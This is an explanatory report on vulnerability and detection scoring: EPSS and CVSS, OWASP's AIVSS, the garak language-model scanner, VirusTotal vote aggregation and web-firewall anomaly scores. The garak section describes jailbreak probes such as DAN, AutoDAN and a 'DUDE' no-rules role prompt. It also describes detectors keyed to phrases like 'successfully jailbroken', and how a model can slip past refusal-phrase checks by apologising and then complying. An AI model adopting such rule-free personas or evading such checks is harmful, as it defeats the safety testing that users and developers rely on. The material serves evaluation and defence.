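FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines an EPSS score as the probability of observing any attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The first version had only 16 variables, so that people could calculate it in a spreadsheet (Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*). Since version 2, EPSS has used machine learning with hundreds of variables, including the flaw's age, the vendor, words in the description, online mentions and published attack code. The variables also include CVSS answers, but the training data determine how much each answer counts, and its effect can depend on the other variables.

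Anyone with records of attacks can check after 30 days whether EPSS forecasts were calibrated, but no comparable check could show that a CVSS score of 9.8 should have been 9.1.

The current version, EPSS v5, went live on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. In a test on data from May, it scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4, about 0.025 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking (Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*). The measure is probably the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. On that measure, the score for random guessing equals the share of flaws that were exploited, which would be about 2.5% in this test.

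That base rate also limits how well CVSS can forecast exploitation. Empirical Security, which builds EPSS, notes that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more can mean fixing over half of all published flaws. Even if this policy caught every exploited flaw, fewer than 5% of the flaws it selected would be exploited, and the likelihood ratio of a score of 7.0 or more would be about 2 at best.

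The ranking score doesn't measure calibration. Empirical Security reports that it refined the step that turns the model's output into probabilities, but its announcement gives no calibration figures. Some forecasts changed considerably when version 5 went live. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows one flaw's forecast rising from 0.09% to 0.69% that day. One flaw isn't enough to tell which forecast was better. Among 10,000 similar flaws, about 9 would be exploited if the old forecast were right and about 69 if the new one were.

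### What counts as exploited

EPSS can be calibrated only to observed attacks. FIRST points out that a flaw attacked without anyone noticing looks the same in the data as one that was never attacked. If sensors detected only half of all exploited flaws, a well-calibrated forecast of 10% would correspond to a true probability of 20%. The error would be larger for products that few sensors cover.

"Exploited" also covers very different amounts of activity. An attempt counts even if it fails, and a single day of activity is enough. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all known exploited flaws never appeared in more than one in 5,000 organisations, and that fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten.

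The forecast therefore covers exploitation anywhere in the world, not at a particular company. FIRST suggests combining forecasts to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one flaw in a set, such as all those in an office. For 100 independent flaws at 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But that is the chance that at least one of these flaws will be exploited somewhere in the world, which is much higher than the chance that one will be exploited in that office.

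Outsiders can't fully check the label either. Commercial partners supply attack data on condition that FIRST doesn't share it, and FIRST doesn't publish the model or code. CERT/CC calls the process opaque even to members of the EPSS interest group. The daily forecasts leave out recent attacks, partly to protect the partners' data, so a flaw under attack today can have a low EPSS score. FIRST tells users to trust direct evidence over the forecast.

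The US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is a public alternative. *Ties at the Top* (2026) compares CVSS with EPSS, using a later listing in that catalogue as the outcome. Anyone can reproduce that label, but the listing date doesn't show when exploitation began.

### Putting severity and likelihood together

CVSS and EPSS often disagree about what to fix first, which is expected if they measure different things. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski and colleagues (2025) applied them and two other systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. Four unrelated rankings would share fewer than one flaw on average, so the systems agreed somewhat, but not much. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cautions that this result doesn't show that combining the systems would work better.

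To decide which flaw to fix first, a company should in principle multiply the probability of an attack on each by the loss it would cause. A 0.1% chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $5,000, and a 40% chance of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of $8,000, so the company should fix the second flaw first. If the first attack would cost $10 million instead, it should fix the first flaw first. CVSS might rate these flaws 9.8 and 6.5, but nobody could tell from those scores that the first attack would cost 250 or 500 times as much as the second.

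Spring and colleagues prefer to avoid numbers. Their alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision tree with questions about current exploitation, exposure and possible harm to people. It leads to a decision, such as deferring the fix. They describe it as a hypothesis that needs testing before it replaces CVSS.

### The same scores in AI security

NVIDIA's points for high and medium findings in agent skills turn categories into numbers much as CVSS does, and other AI security tools use CVSS itself. AWS Security Agent, an AI tool that tests applications by attacking them, gives each finding from these tests a severity and a set of CVSS answers. AWS's *Severity ratings and CVSS metrics* advises immediate attention for any finding with a network attack vector, low complexity and a high impact on confidentiality or integrity. Such a finding can score as low as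 4.5 under the version 3.1 formula if the attacker needs administrator rights and a click from the victim. A score of 4.5 is "medium", and according to the same page, medium findings need fixing only "in a reasonable timeframe".

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. The project announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to the security company Spektion, it was still at that version and at an early stage in mid-2026. The formula has four inputs: a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, an "Agentic AI Risk Score", a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. The agentic score covers properties such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use (*OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*).

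OWASP presents the AIVSS result as a risk score for setting priorities, but one of its main inputs is a CVSS score, which FIRST says does not measure risk. AIVSS may also count some facts twice. For example, an analyst may rate a flaw's impact as high because the agent can make payments, and the agent's access to tools then raises the score again. AIVSS also adds several questions to CVSS, and Spring and colleagues expected systems that simply add questions to inherit CVSS's inconsistent answers.

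EPSS can't fill the gap, because it covers only flaws with an entry in the public CVE catalogue. A malicious skill or a weakness in one company's agent usually has none. Developers could still test many of the inputs themselves:

| Input | Where it appears | Outcome to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, privileges, user interaction | CVSS, AWS | How often test attacks succeed under the stated conditions |
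| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | CVSS, AWS | What a successful attack reads, changes or shuts down |
| Autonomy and access to tools | AIVSS | Damage in incidents with more and less independent agents |
| Threat multiplier | AIVSS | Attacks observed in the following month |
| Mitigation factor | AIVSS | Success rate of the same attacks with the defence on and off |

The AWS tool is well suited to checking the first two rows, since it carries out attacks and could record what each one required and achieved. Comparing agents by autonomy would be harder, because it requires reports of many incidents, including minor ones. The final severity score can't be tested this way until someone defines severity as a quantity measurable after an attack, such as money lost or hours of repair work.

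## garak: grading a language model against other models

NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak tests a language model, or a chatbot built on one, by sending prompts designed to make it misbehave and counting how often they succeed. The paper *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) compares the tool to Nmap, a network scanner that sends packets to computers and analyses the replies. garak was still being developed in October 2026, with version 0.17.2 in pre-release.

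A *probe* is a set of prompts aimed at one kind of failure, and a *detector* checks whether an answer is a failure. Many detectors are string rules like those in skill scanners. For example, the detector dan.DAN looks for "DAN", "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken" in the answer. DAN stands for "do anything now", a type of prompt that asks a model to play a character without rules. Other detectors are trained classifiers, such as those for toxic language.

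### From prompts to a pass rate

The probe dan.AutoDANCached contains stored jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. An algorithm called AutoDAN generated them. By default, garak sends each prompt five times, because a model's answers vary. A detector scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the default threshold for a hit is 0.5. The pass rate is the share of answers without a hit.

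NVIDIA's *Viewing Audit Job Results* includes a report from July 2025 on a small model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B. Two detectors, dan.DAN and MitigationBypass, scored its answers to this probe. MitigationBypass looks for phrases typical of a refusal and counts an answer without one as a failure. The pass rate was 100% with dan.DAN and 66.7% with MitigationBypass, and garak gave the probe the lower figure.

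The developers had run the same probe on other models. In garak's reference file from May 2025, the average pass rate is 67% with the MitigationBypass detector, but every model scores 100% with the dan.DAN detector. These jailbreaks probably don't ask the model to call itself DAN, so dan.DAN has nothing to detect. In NVIDIA's example from November 2025, dan.DAN is the only detector listed for the probe, and the same small model scores 100%. Dropping MitigationBypass is enough to explain the improvement.

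A pass rate can also understate the danger, since an attacker can keep trying until a prompt works. garak's *Reporting* therefore describes a second measure, hit@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of the n answers to a prompt were hits, the estimate is:

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For a prompt that succeeded once in five attempts, hit@1 is 20%, hit@3 is 60% and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages these figures over all the prompts in a probe.

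### An absolute grade and a relative one

garak gives each pass rate two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The first depends only on the pass rate. The developers chose the cut-offs from experience, and in NVIDIA's example 66.7% gets a 3 and 100% gets a 5. The second grade compares the model with a reference set of other models, using a *z-score*:

z = (model's pass rate − average pass rate of the reference models) ÷ their standard deviation

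The standard deviation measures how widely the reference models' pass rates vary. On dan.DanInTheWild, a probe with jailbreaks collected from the internet, the reference models' average pass rate is 38.4% and the standard deviation is 20.3 percentage points. A model that passes 60% of the time has a z-score of (60 − 38.4) ÷ 20.3 = 1.06, so it is about one standard deviation better than average. The relative grades are "great" for the top 15% of models, "terrible" for the bottom 15% and "average" for the middle 10%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a z-score of 1.06 is just inside the top 15%.

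The model still fails 40% of the time. garak's *Calibration* page says that a model can have a great z-score and a low absolute score, because the other models may have done badly too. An average model would fail this probe 62% of the time. garak uses the lower of the two grades, and a pass rate of 66.7% only got a 3, so 60% can't get a higher grade than that.

The comparison accounts for differences in difficulty between probes. On a probe that tries to provoke toxic language, the reference models pass 97.3% of the time on average, so 60% would be a very poor result. The comparison also needs no base rate of attacks, because garak carries out the attacks itself. A pass rate measures how often the model withstands a particular attack, but not how often anyone will attempt it. The developers call the comparison "calibration", but it doesn't turn a score into a probability of harm.

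The z-score works poorly when the reference models disagree sharply. On a probe with variations of one well-known DAN prompt, the average pass rate measured by the dan.DAN detector is 40.5% and the standard deviation is 46.4 points, so most models must pass either nearly always or hardly ever. A model that failed every time would have a z-score of −0.87, which is above the bottom 15% of a normal distribution. Only the absolute grade protects against this. When all the reference models have the same pass rate, the standard deviation is zero, so the developers set a minimum to avoid dividing by zero.

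### When the reference models change

The reference set in NVIDIA's two examples has 23 models of very different sizes, including a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and a 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The developers want recent models of various sizes, preferably ones they can download, and no more than two from the same provider, but the May 2025 set has three from Meta and three from Qwen. A company testing a large model may not learn much from seeing it do better than an average that includes very small ones.

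One new reference model can shift the scale. Between 22 and 27 May 2025, the average on the probe with variations of a DAN prompt rose from 37.8% to 40.5%, which is exactly the change that would result from adding one model with a perfect score to a set of 22. Replacing the whole set could have a much larger effect. If a new set averaged 60% on dan.DanInTheWild, the score of the model in the example above would drop from 1.06 to 0, even if its answers stayed the same.

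Updating the set of comparison models too rarely is also a problem, because a model can look good next to outdated ones. The developers acknowledge this trade-off. NVIDIA's example from November 2025 still used the set from May.

### Combining the probes

garak groups probes into families and can give each family a single figure. The documentation lists six ways to calculate it, and its sample configuration uses the minimum. Both of NVIDIA's example reports use the lower quartile, the value that a quarter of the results fall below. In March 2026, Martin (2026), in *docs*, a proposed update to the documentation of NVIDIA's guardrails software, noted that family figures were now lower quartiles instead of means. Older and newer tables are therefore not directly comparable.

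The table compares three invented families with the same mean:

| Pass rates of the eight probes | Mean | Median | Lower quartile | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 100%, one at 40% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Five at 100%, three at 80% | 92.5% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| All at 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

In the first family, one attack works 60% of the time, and an attacker who finds it has no reason to try the other seven. This family ranks last by its minimum but first by its lower quartile. A developer could also raise the lower quartile by adding easy probes. The May 2025 reference runs used 13 probes with encoded text, and in a family of that size the lower quartile doesn't depend on how bad the two worst results are.

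The other two options are the mean minus one standard deviation, which penalises uneven results, and the proportion of probes passed, which does not reflect how badly a model failed the rest. The developers advise against averages such as the mean and median because they hide a lot of information.

The minimum always reflects the worst probe result, but it is sensitive to chance. Suppose a model passes 95% of the time on each of 20 probes, and garak collects 15 answers per probe. If the answers are independent, there is about a 52% chance that at least one probe will show a pass rate of 80% or lower. Adding a probe can lower the minimum but never raise it, so larger families tend to look worse.

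Since January 2026, garak has also been able to combine the results of a whole run into one number from 1 to 5. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, the program first takes the lower of the two grades for each pair of probe and detector. It then calculates the harmonic mean of these grades for the most important probes (tier 1), and another for tier 2. The harmonic mean is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which gives low grades more influence than an ordinary average does. In the final number, tier 1 counts twice as much as tier 2, and the program ignores the lower tiers.

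If tier 1 has nine grades of 5 and one of 1, its harmonic mean is 10 ÷ (9 ÷ 5 + 1) = 3.6, compared with an ordinary average of 4.6. If all the grades in tier 2 are 5s, the final score is 4.0. If tier 1 instead has 99 grades of 5 and one of 1, the final score is 4.9, so the failure barely lowers it. leondz (2025), who proposed the score in *reporting*, argues that combining the two grades for one result with anything but a minimum would conceal important failures. The same argument seems to apply to combining different probes, where the proposal uses an average.

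leondz rejected a percentage because 100% would suggest that a model is fully secure, which garak can never show. The documentation calls relying on the single number instead of the full report "a security risk". It also warns that scores are comparable only between runs with the same version and settings, and that a newer version will most likely give the same model a lower score. The program prints a checksum so that users can tell when two scores are not comparable.

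### Detector errors in the grade

Deciding what counts as a failure is hard even for a person. NVIDIA's page shows five answers to a prompt to become "DUDE", an AI without rules. Two are refusals, two accept the role without revealing anything dangerous, and one gives vague steps for building an unrestricted text generator. The pass rate is 40% if only a refusal counts as a pass, and arguably 100% if only dangerous content counts as a failure.

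String rules add their own errors. Derczynski and colleagues write that such detectors find only a single known issue and don't generalise to new ones. MitigationBypass can wrongly flag a model that refuses in unfamiliar words, or miss a failure when a model apologises and then complies. In a garak discussion from early 2025, a contributor complained that some of the detector's phrases made it too easy to miss failures.

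Suppose a model fails in 2% of its answers, and a detector catches 80% of failures but also flags 5% of safe answers. Of 1,000 answers, 20 are failures, and the detector catches 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe answers. The observed failure rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged answers are safe. A model that never failed would have an observed rate of 5%, and one that failed in 4% of its answers would have an observed rate of 8%.

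The effect on hit@k is larger. With five attempts per prompt, the perfectly safe model would have a hit@5 of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the detector's errors were independent. Errors on answers to the same prompt are probably related, which would make the figure lower.

These errors affect the z-score less than the absolute grade if the detector has the same error rates for every model. The differences between observed pass rates are then 75% of the true differences (80% minus 5%), and the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The z-score therefore stays the same, apart from the effects of chance and the minimum standard deviation.

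But a string rule is unlikely to have the same error rates for every model, because models word their refusals differently. If a new model refuses in phrases that the rule doesn't contain, its pass rate drops even though it is no less safe. A five-point drop would lower the z-score by only 0.25 on dan.DanInTheWild, but by about 1.7 on a probe where the reference models' results have a standard deviation of only 3 points.

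Something similar may have happened in the scans Martin described, which tested a chatbot based on Llama 3.3 70B with different levels of protection. Adding general instructions to the prompt reduced the pass rate on probes about controversial topics from 45% to 13%. The instructions may have made the chatbot less safe, or it may have started to steer users back to its own subject without using a standard refusal phrase.

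### Measuring the detectors

garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the developers now test detectors on labelled answers. Some labels come from people and others from language models, so the results partly measure agreement with another automated judge. The developers rank detectors by F1, call anything above 0.8 "excellent", and store the results in a file that comes with the program. They haven't tested every detector.

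An F1 score depends on how common failures are among the labelled answers. If half of them were failures, the detector in the example above would have an F1 of 0.86, which is "excellent". If 2% were failures, its F1 would be 0.38, which is "poor". Users need the detector's recall and false positive rate to judge how it would do on their own model.

garak uses these two rates in its confidence intervals, which are on by default. The program draws 10,000 random samples from the recorded results, calculates the failure rate for each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95%. If it knows the detector's error rates, it also allows for them, much as the Rogan–Gladen formula does. Otherwise it assumes a perfect detector.

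If garak assumed a perfect detector, the interval for the 65 hits in 1,000 answers would be about 5% to 8%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. With the correct error rates, it would be roughly 0% to 4%. But error rates measured on one set of answers may be wrong for a model that writes differently. The documentation also mentions the correction only for the intervals, not the grades.

garak calculates no interval for fewer than 30 answers. The reference averages suggest that dan.AutoDANCached has only three prompts, so the pass rate of 66.7% in NVIDIA's first example probably means 10 answers out of 15. Even with a perfect detector, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%. The z-score could then be anywhere from −1.0 to 0.7, although the report shows it as zero and labels the model "average".

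## VirusTotal: combining many detectors when no one knows the truth

garak can correct for a detector's errors only if someone has measured them on labelled answers. For most suspicious files, nobody has a reliable label. A common substitute is to run many detectors on the same file and count how many flag it. VirusTotal makes this easy, since anyone can upload a file to its website and have dozens of antivirus engines check it.

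VirusTotal reports each engine's result and a total such as 5/60, but gives no verdict of its own. According to VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts*, a file isn't necessarily bad at 5/60 or good at 0/60. VirusTotal also lists "timeout" and "unable to process file type" separately from "undetected", but neither a count of flags nor a sum of points shows the difference.

Researchers usually turn the results into one label by choosing a threshold t and calling a file malicious if at least t engines flag it, so every engine has a weight of 1. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they labelled files, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those set t at 1. Thresholds are still the usual method, according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of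 Evasive Techniques* (2025). *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends requiring at least four flags, because higher thresholds make the labels more reliable but miss much more malware.

### Daily scans for 396 days

Zhu and colleagues chose 14,423 Windows programs that users had uploaded for the first time on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day, and the rest by none. The team had VirusTotal rescan every file daily until 30 September 2019 and compared the results of 65 engines. They lost 18 of the 396 days to technical problems.

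They counted a *flip* whenever an engine changed its label for a file from one day to the next. They found 2.57 million flips among 342 million daily labels, or about 0.75%, but these affected 91% of the files. About 68% of flips belonged to glitches, in which the label changed and then changed back the next day. Two-thirds of all flips followed an update to the engine. In another 15%, an engine with the same version number and update date gave different labels on consecutive days, which Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain.

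Waiting for the labels to settle didn't help much. After 50 days, only 9.4% of the files had labels that no engine would change again before the study ended. The combined label was far more stable, provided the threshold was neither very low nor very high:

| Threshold | Always harmless | Always malicious | Label changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 engine | 9.4% | 49.0% | 41.6% |
| 2 engines | 48.4% | 48.6% | 3.1% |
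| 40 engines | 53.3% | 16.4% | 30.2% |

For thresholds from 2 to 31, fewer than 10% of files ever changed label, compared with 45% at a threshold of 50. The most popular threshold, 1, was one of the least stable, because a wrong flag from any one of the many engines is enough to mislabel a harmless file. If 65 engines each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, independently of one another, 48% of harmless files would have at least one flag, but only 0.05% would have five or more.

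### Engines that vote together

But the engines are not independent. Zhu and colleagues compared the label histories of every pair and found that 16 of the 65 engines formed five tight groups. The largest group consisted of BitDefender, GData, ESET-NOD32, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, two engines from this group had nearly identical histories for 98% of the files. Some groups have an obvious explanation. ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, and Avast and AVG merged in 2016. But Microsoft and Cyren were grouped with two McAfee engines, although the three companies are separate.

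A group like this can reach a threshold by itself. If six of the 65 engines always gave the same answer and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, at least 1% of harmless files would get five or more flags. That is about 20 times as many as if all 65 engines made their errors independently.

Four other engines, AegisLab, Comodo, Arcabit and F-Secure, seemed to follow with a delay, often changing a label within a week of another engine making the same change. Zhu and colleagues caution that these engines may not have copied anyone, since engines can also react at different speeds to the same outside blacklist. In a later check on 2,071 Android apps, most of the largest group was still together, but other engines now followed the four.

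Engines can influence one another in several ways. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that VirusTotal shares the results of each scan with the companies whose engines took part, which use them to improve their products. Krisiloff's *Measure Twice, Quarantine Once* calls this a feedback loop. Companies also exchange the evidence behind their verdicts. For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors. Each program contacted unique web addresses, so the team could trace who passed the information on. Only 17% of the vendors shared what they had extracted, and four central vendors did much of the redistribution. Two engines can therefore agree because they have the same source, even if neither has seen the other's verdict.

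### Stable labels can be wrong

To test accuracy, Zhu and colleagues needed files that they knew were malicious or harmless and that no engine had seen. They used two obfuscation tools, which disguise a program's code, to make 120 new versions of four ransomware programs and 80 of two harmless programs. They included the harmless versions because honest developers also obfuscate code to protect it from copying. Another 156 harmless programs were not obfuscated.

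With the undisguised programs as the harmless files, thresholds from 2 to 15 worked well. However, about three-quarters of the engines wrongly flagged some of the disguised programs, and a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Well-known engines such as Microsoft's and Symantec's often made this mistake. Reaching 95% precision with these programs required a threshold between about 45 and 55, which meant missing up to half of the malware. Labels based on such high thresholds were also unstable in the year-long study.

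These figures come from only four malicious programs and two disguised harmless ones, so other programs could give quite different results. *AndroTruth* (2025) collects Android malware from experts' reports. More than 42 engines flagged every sample of its Cookiethief family, but no engine flagged some of its Gigabud samples, so no threshold could have caught those.

### Estimating error rates without labels

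A threshold counts every engine's verdict equally, however accurate the engine is. With labelled files, a developer could measure each engine's recall and false positive rate and calculate its weight from them, as in the first section. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate error rates without labels. In their problem, several doctors had assessed the same patients and disagreed, and nobody knew who was right.

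Their method treats the true class of each item as hidden. It assumes that each detector has fixed error rates and that the detectors are conditionally independent. A procedure called *expectation-maximisation* (EM) then alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current guess about each item's class to estimate the base rate and every detector's error rates.
2. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability for each item's class.

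The procedure can start with a majority vote and continue until the numbers stop changing. An item with a 51% probability of being malicious counts as 0.51 malicious items and 0.49 harmless ones in the next round.

In an invented example, three detectors scan 1,000 files, of which 200 are malicious. Detector A catches 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The rates are 60% and 10% for B, and 50% and 25% for C. The person running the method can see only the first two columns of the table.

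| Flagged by | Files | Majority vote | Probability after one round | Final probability | Truly malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 55 | Malicious | 99% | 98% | 54 |
| A and B | 57 | Malicious | 91% | 95% | 54 |
| A and C | 45 | Malicious | 68% | 80% | 36 |
| A only | 63 | Harmless | 21% | 57% | 36 |
| B and C | 25 | Malicious | 51% | 24% | 6 |
| B only | 63 | Harmless | 11% | 10% | 6 |
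| C only | 175 | Harmless | 3% | 2% | 4 |
| None | 517 | Harmless | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4 |

The majority vote labels 182 files malicious. Measured against those labels, B's recall is 137 of 182, or 75%, and C's is 69%. Both figures are too high because B and C helped set the labels. Even so, applying Bayes' rule with these rates lowers the probability that a file flagged only by B and C is malicious from 100% to 51%. Repeating the two steps, estimating the rates and then applying Bayes' rule, lowers it to 24% and recovers the true error rates of all three detectors. A flag from A alone turns out to be stronger evidence than flags from both B and C, so the majority vote was wrong about most files flagged only by A and most files flagged only by B and C.

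The information comes from how often the detectors agree. A flags 220 files and B flags 200, so they would both flag about 44 files if their results were unrelated. They actually both flag 112, an excess of 68. The excess is 34 for A and C, and 20 for B and C. Since B and C each have more excess agreement with A than with each other, A must follow the hidden class most closely.

Estimating error rates without knowing the truth takes at least three detectors. Three detectors produce eight patterns of flags, whose shares must add up to 100%, so there are seven independent numbers to estimate seven unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each detector. Even then, swapping the labels "malicious" and "harmless" would fit the data equally well, so one has to assume that most of the detectors are better than guessing.

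### Weighting engines and rules

In *Better Malware Ground Truth* (2015), Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues applied a model of this kind to antivirus engines. They used 279,327 files that first appeared on VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Their model, trained without labels, was consistently more accurate than every rule of the form "at least k of n engines".

They judged accuracy against labels derived from later information about the files. Zhu and colleagues object that these labels weren't real ground truth for the malware and that the test assumed labels become stable after four weeks, which their own data contradict. Such a test might count a mistake as correct if a group of engines repeated it for months.

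The model also started from the assumptions that roughly half of the files were malicious and that the engines had few false positives but many misses, as Du, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*. These assumptions are reasonable for uploads to VirusTotal. The first would be badly wrong for a registry where 0.3% of skills are malicious, although a large amount of data can outweigh it.

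Data programming, which Alexander Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, extends the idea to hand-written rules. Experts write short programs called labelling functions, each of which votes for a class or abstains. The method uses the functions' agreements and disagreements to estimate how accurate they are, and gives each item a probability instead of a fixed label. Those probabilities then serve as training data for a second model, which can learn from features that none of the rules use.

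A developer could treat SkillSpector's patterns as labelling functions and run them on tens of thousands of unlabelled skills. This would replace the points for "high" and "medium" with weights estimated from data, with little effort. But many of the patterns overlap, and they don't all look for the same thing. Either problem can make the estimated weights badly wrong.

### When one detector copies another

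Suppose C is replaced by an exact copy of B in the example above. B and its copy always outvote A, so the majority vote is always the same as B's. EM starts from that vote and stays there. B and its copy appear to have a recall of 100% and no false positives, although they miss 40% of the malicious files, and 80 of the 200 files they flag are harmless. A, the best detector, appears to have a recall of only 56%. The estimated base rate happens to be correct at 20%, so checking it would not reveal these errors.

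Real engines rarely copy each other so perfectly, but partial copying pushes the estimates in the same direction. It also makes simple majority votes less reliable. Du and colleagues calculated that a majority of 50 independent detectors would catch almost all malware (99.9%) even if each one missed 30% of it. If the 50 detectors were five groups of ten identical ones, a majority would catch 84%.

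Detectors can also be dependent without influencing each other, because some malware is harder to detect. If every engine caught 90% of easy samples and 10% of hard ones, and the two kinds were equally common, each engine would have a recall of 50%. Two independent engines with that recall would both catch 25% of the malware, but two of the engines in this example would both catch 41%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of one fixed error rate per engine may not hold for this reason. A file like the undetected Gigabud samples would look harmless.

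### When detectors look for different things

The hidden class in these models is whatever best explains the agreement among the detectors, and the user labels it "malicious". If most engines react to obfuscation, as many did in Zhu and colleagues' test, the class may be closer to "obfuscated".

Suppose a registry has 1,000 skills, of which 300 ask for excessive permissions. Malware makes up 5% of those 300 and 5% of the rest. Three scanners look for excessive permissions, and each catches 90% of such skills and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A fourth scanner looks for known malware, and it catches 90% of the malware and wrongly flags 1% of the other skills.

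EM would find a class that matches excessive permissions, because three of the four scanners agree about it. The malware scanner flags 5.45% of the skills in that class and 5.45% of the skills outside it, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its weight is zero. If only the malware scanner flagged a skill, the model would give that skill a 0.06% probability of belonging to the class, even though 83% of the skills this scanner flags contain malware.

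The scanners on ClawHub seem to be a real case, since Koc and Paz found that the scanners agreed only slightly more than chance and that their disagreement reflected what each one checked for. Antivirus engines have the same problem with harms outside their usual targets. *Investigating red packet fraud in Android applications* (2025) examined 52 apps that users had accused of cheating them with false promises of cash rewards. No engine on VirusTotal flagged 25 of the apps, and only 11 had three or more flags. The apps may well have been fraudulent, but a model that treated the absence of flags as evidence would rate them as less likely to be harmful.

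A developer should therefore group the detectors by the property they look for and estimate a separate hidden class for each group. A skill could then have one probability of containing malware and another of asking for excessive permissions. Each group still needs at least three reasonably independent detectors.

### Modelling dependence and adding labels

The simplest remedy for copying is to count related engines once. *EMBER2024* (2025), a malware dataset, labels a file malicious if at least five products with no known relationship flag it. Related products include those that license the same engine or share data under a public agreement. The dataset labels a file harmless if no product flags it in a scan at least 30 days after its first upload. Files with one to four flags fit neither definition, so tests on this dataset may leave out some of the hardest cases.

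This depends on known relationships, and Microsoft and Cyren would probably have seemed unrelated to McAfee. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the observed groups instead and giving their members less weight. But agreement alone doesn't prove copying, because two excellent detectors also agree most of the time. Shared mistakes are more informative. If two engines wrongly flag the same harmless files far more often than their separate error rates predict, they are probably not independent.

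A statistical model can include such dependence directly. With three detectors, estimating the seven basic unknowns uses all seven available numbers. A fourth detector raises the available numbers to 15 and the unknowns to nine, which leaves six numbers to test whether a pair agrees too often within a class. Data programming also lets whoever writes the rules declare which ones are related. With 65 engines, which form 2,080 pairs, estimating every possible dependence would require a lot of data, and rare malware provides very little.

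Adding detectors can't reveal whether the hidden class is malware, obfuscation or excessive permissions, so someone has to look at some of the items. In the example with the copied detector, a reviewer who checked 50 of the files flagged by B would find about 20 harmless ones, while the model predicts none. In the permissions example, a reviewer who checked 50 of the skills flagged by the malware scanner would find malware in about 41, although the model had given that scanner no weight.

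The weights can also be learned from labeled files. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a second model, a logistic regression, on as few as 100 randomly chosen labeled files. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 80% of the malware, compared with 60% for the best threshold. This would be harder on a registry where 0.3% of skills are malicious, because a random sample of 100 would have a 26% chance of containing any malicious skills.

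## Web application firewalls: weights under attack

Labelled examples can also replace the hand-set points in a web application firewall, a program that inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, relies on OWASP's Core Rule Set, a collection of hand-written rules that look for patterns typical of known attacks. Version 4.0.0 of the rule set had 319 rules.

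Each rule that a request matches adds points to its score: 5 for a critical rule, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* gives a default threshold of 5, and the firewall blocks any request that reaches it. One critical match is therefore enough to block a request, as is a warning plus a notice, but a request with two notices scores 4 and gets through. The website's responses have a separate score, with a threshold of 4. The points are the same in versions 3 and 4 (OWASP CRS, 2026).

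Most attacks that the rules detect get 5 points from a single rule match, so the sum rarely matters at the default threshold. The firewall then works much like Snort, which raises an alarm if any rule matches. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) contrasts Snort's design with SpamAssassin's weighted sum.

OWASP's developers advise against a higher threshold because some kinds of attack have many more rules than others. More than 50 rules detect SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form or other input, so one such attack can easily score 15 or 20. A rare attack that only one rule detects scores 5. Cloudflare, which offers the rule set to its customers, nevertheless uses a default threshold of 40, with 25 and 60 as alternatives. A request needs at least eight critical hits to reach 40. The developers say that this "is not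 a proper implementation" and will let attacks through.

Administrators can also choose among four "paranoia levels". Level 1 is the default, and each higher level adds more rules. Higher levels tend to catch more attacks but also match more harmless requests. In version 3, administrators couldn't tell from the final score which levels had contributed to it, so they couldn't use it to check whether the stricter rules had caused a request to be blocked.

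### Learning the weights

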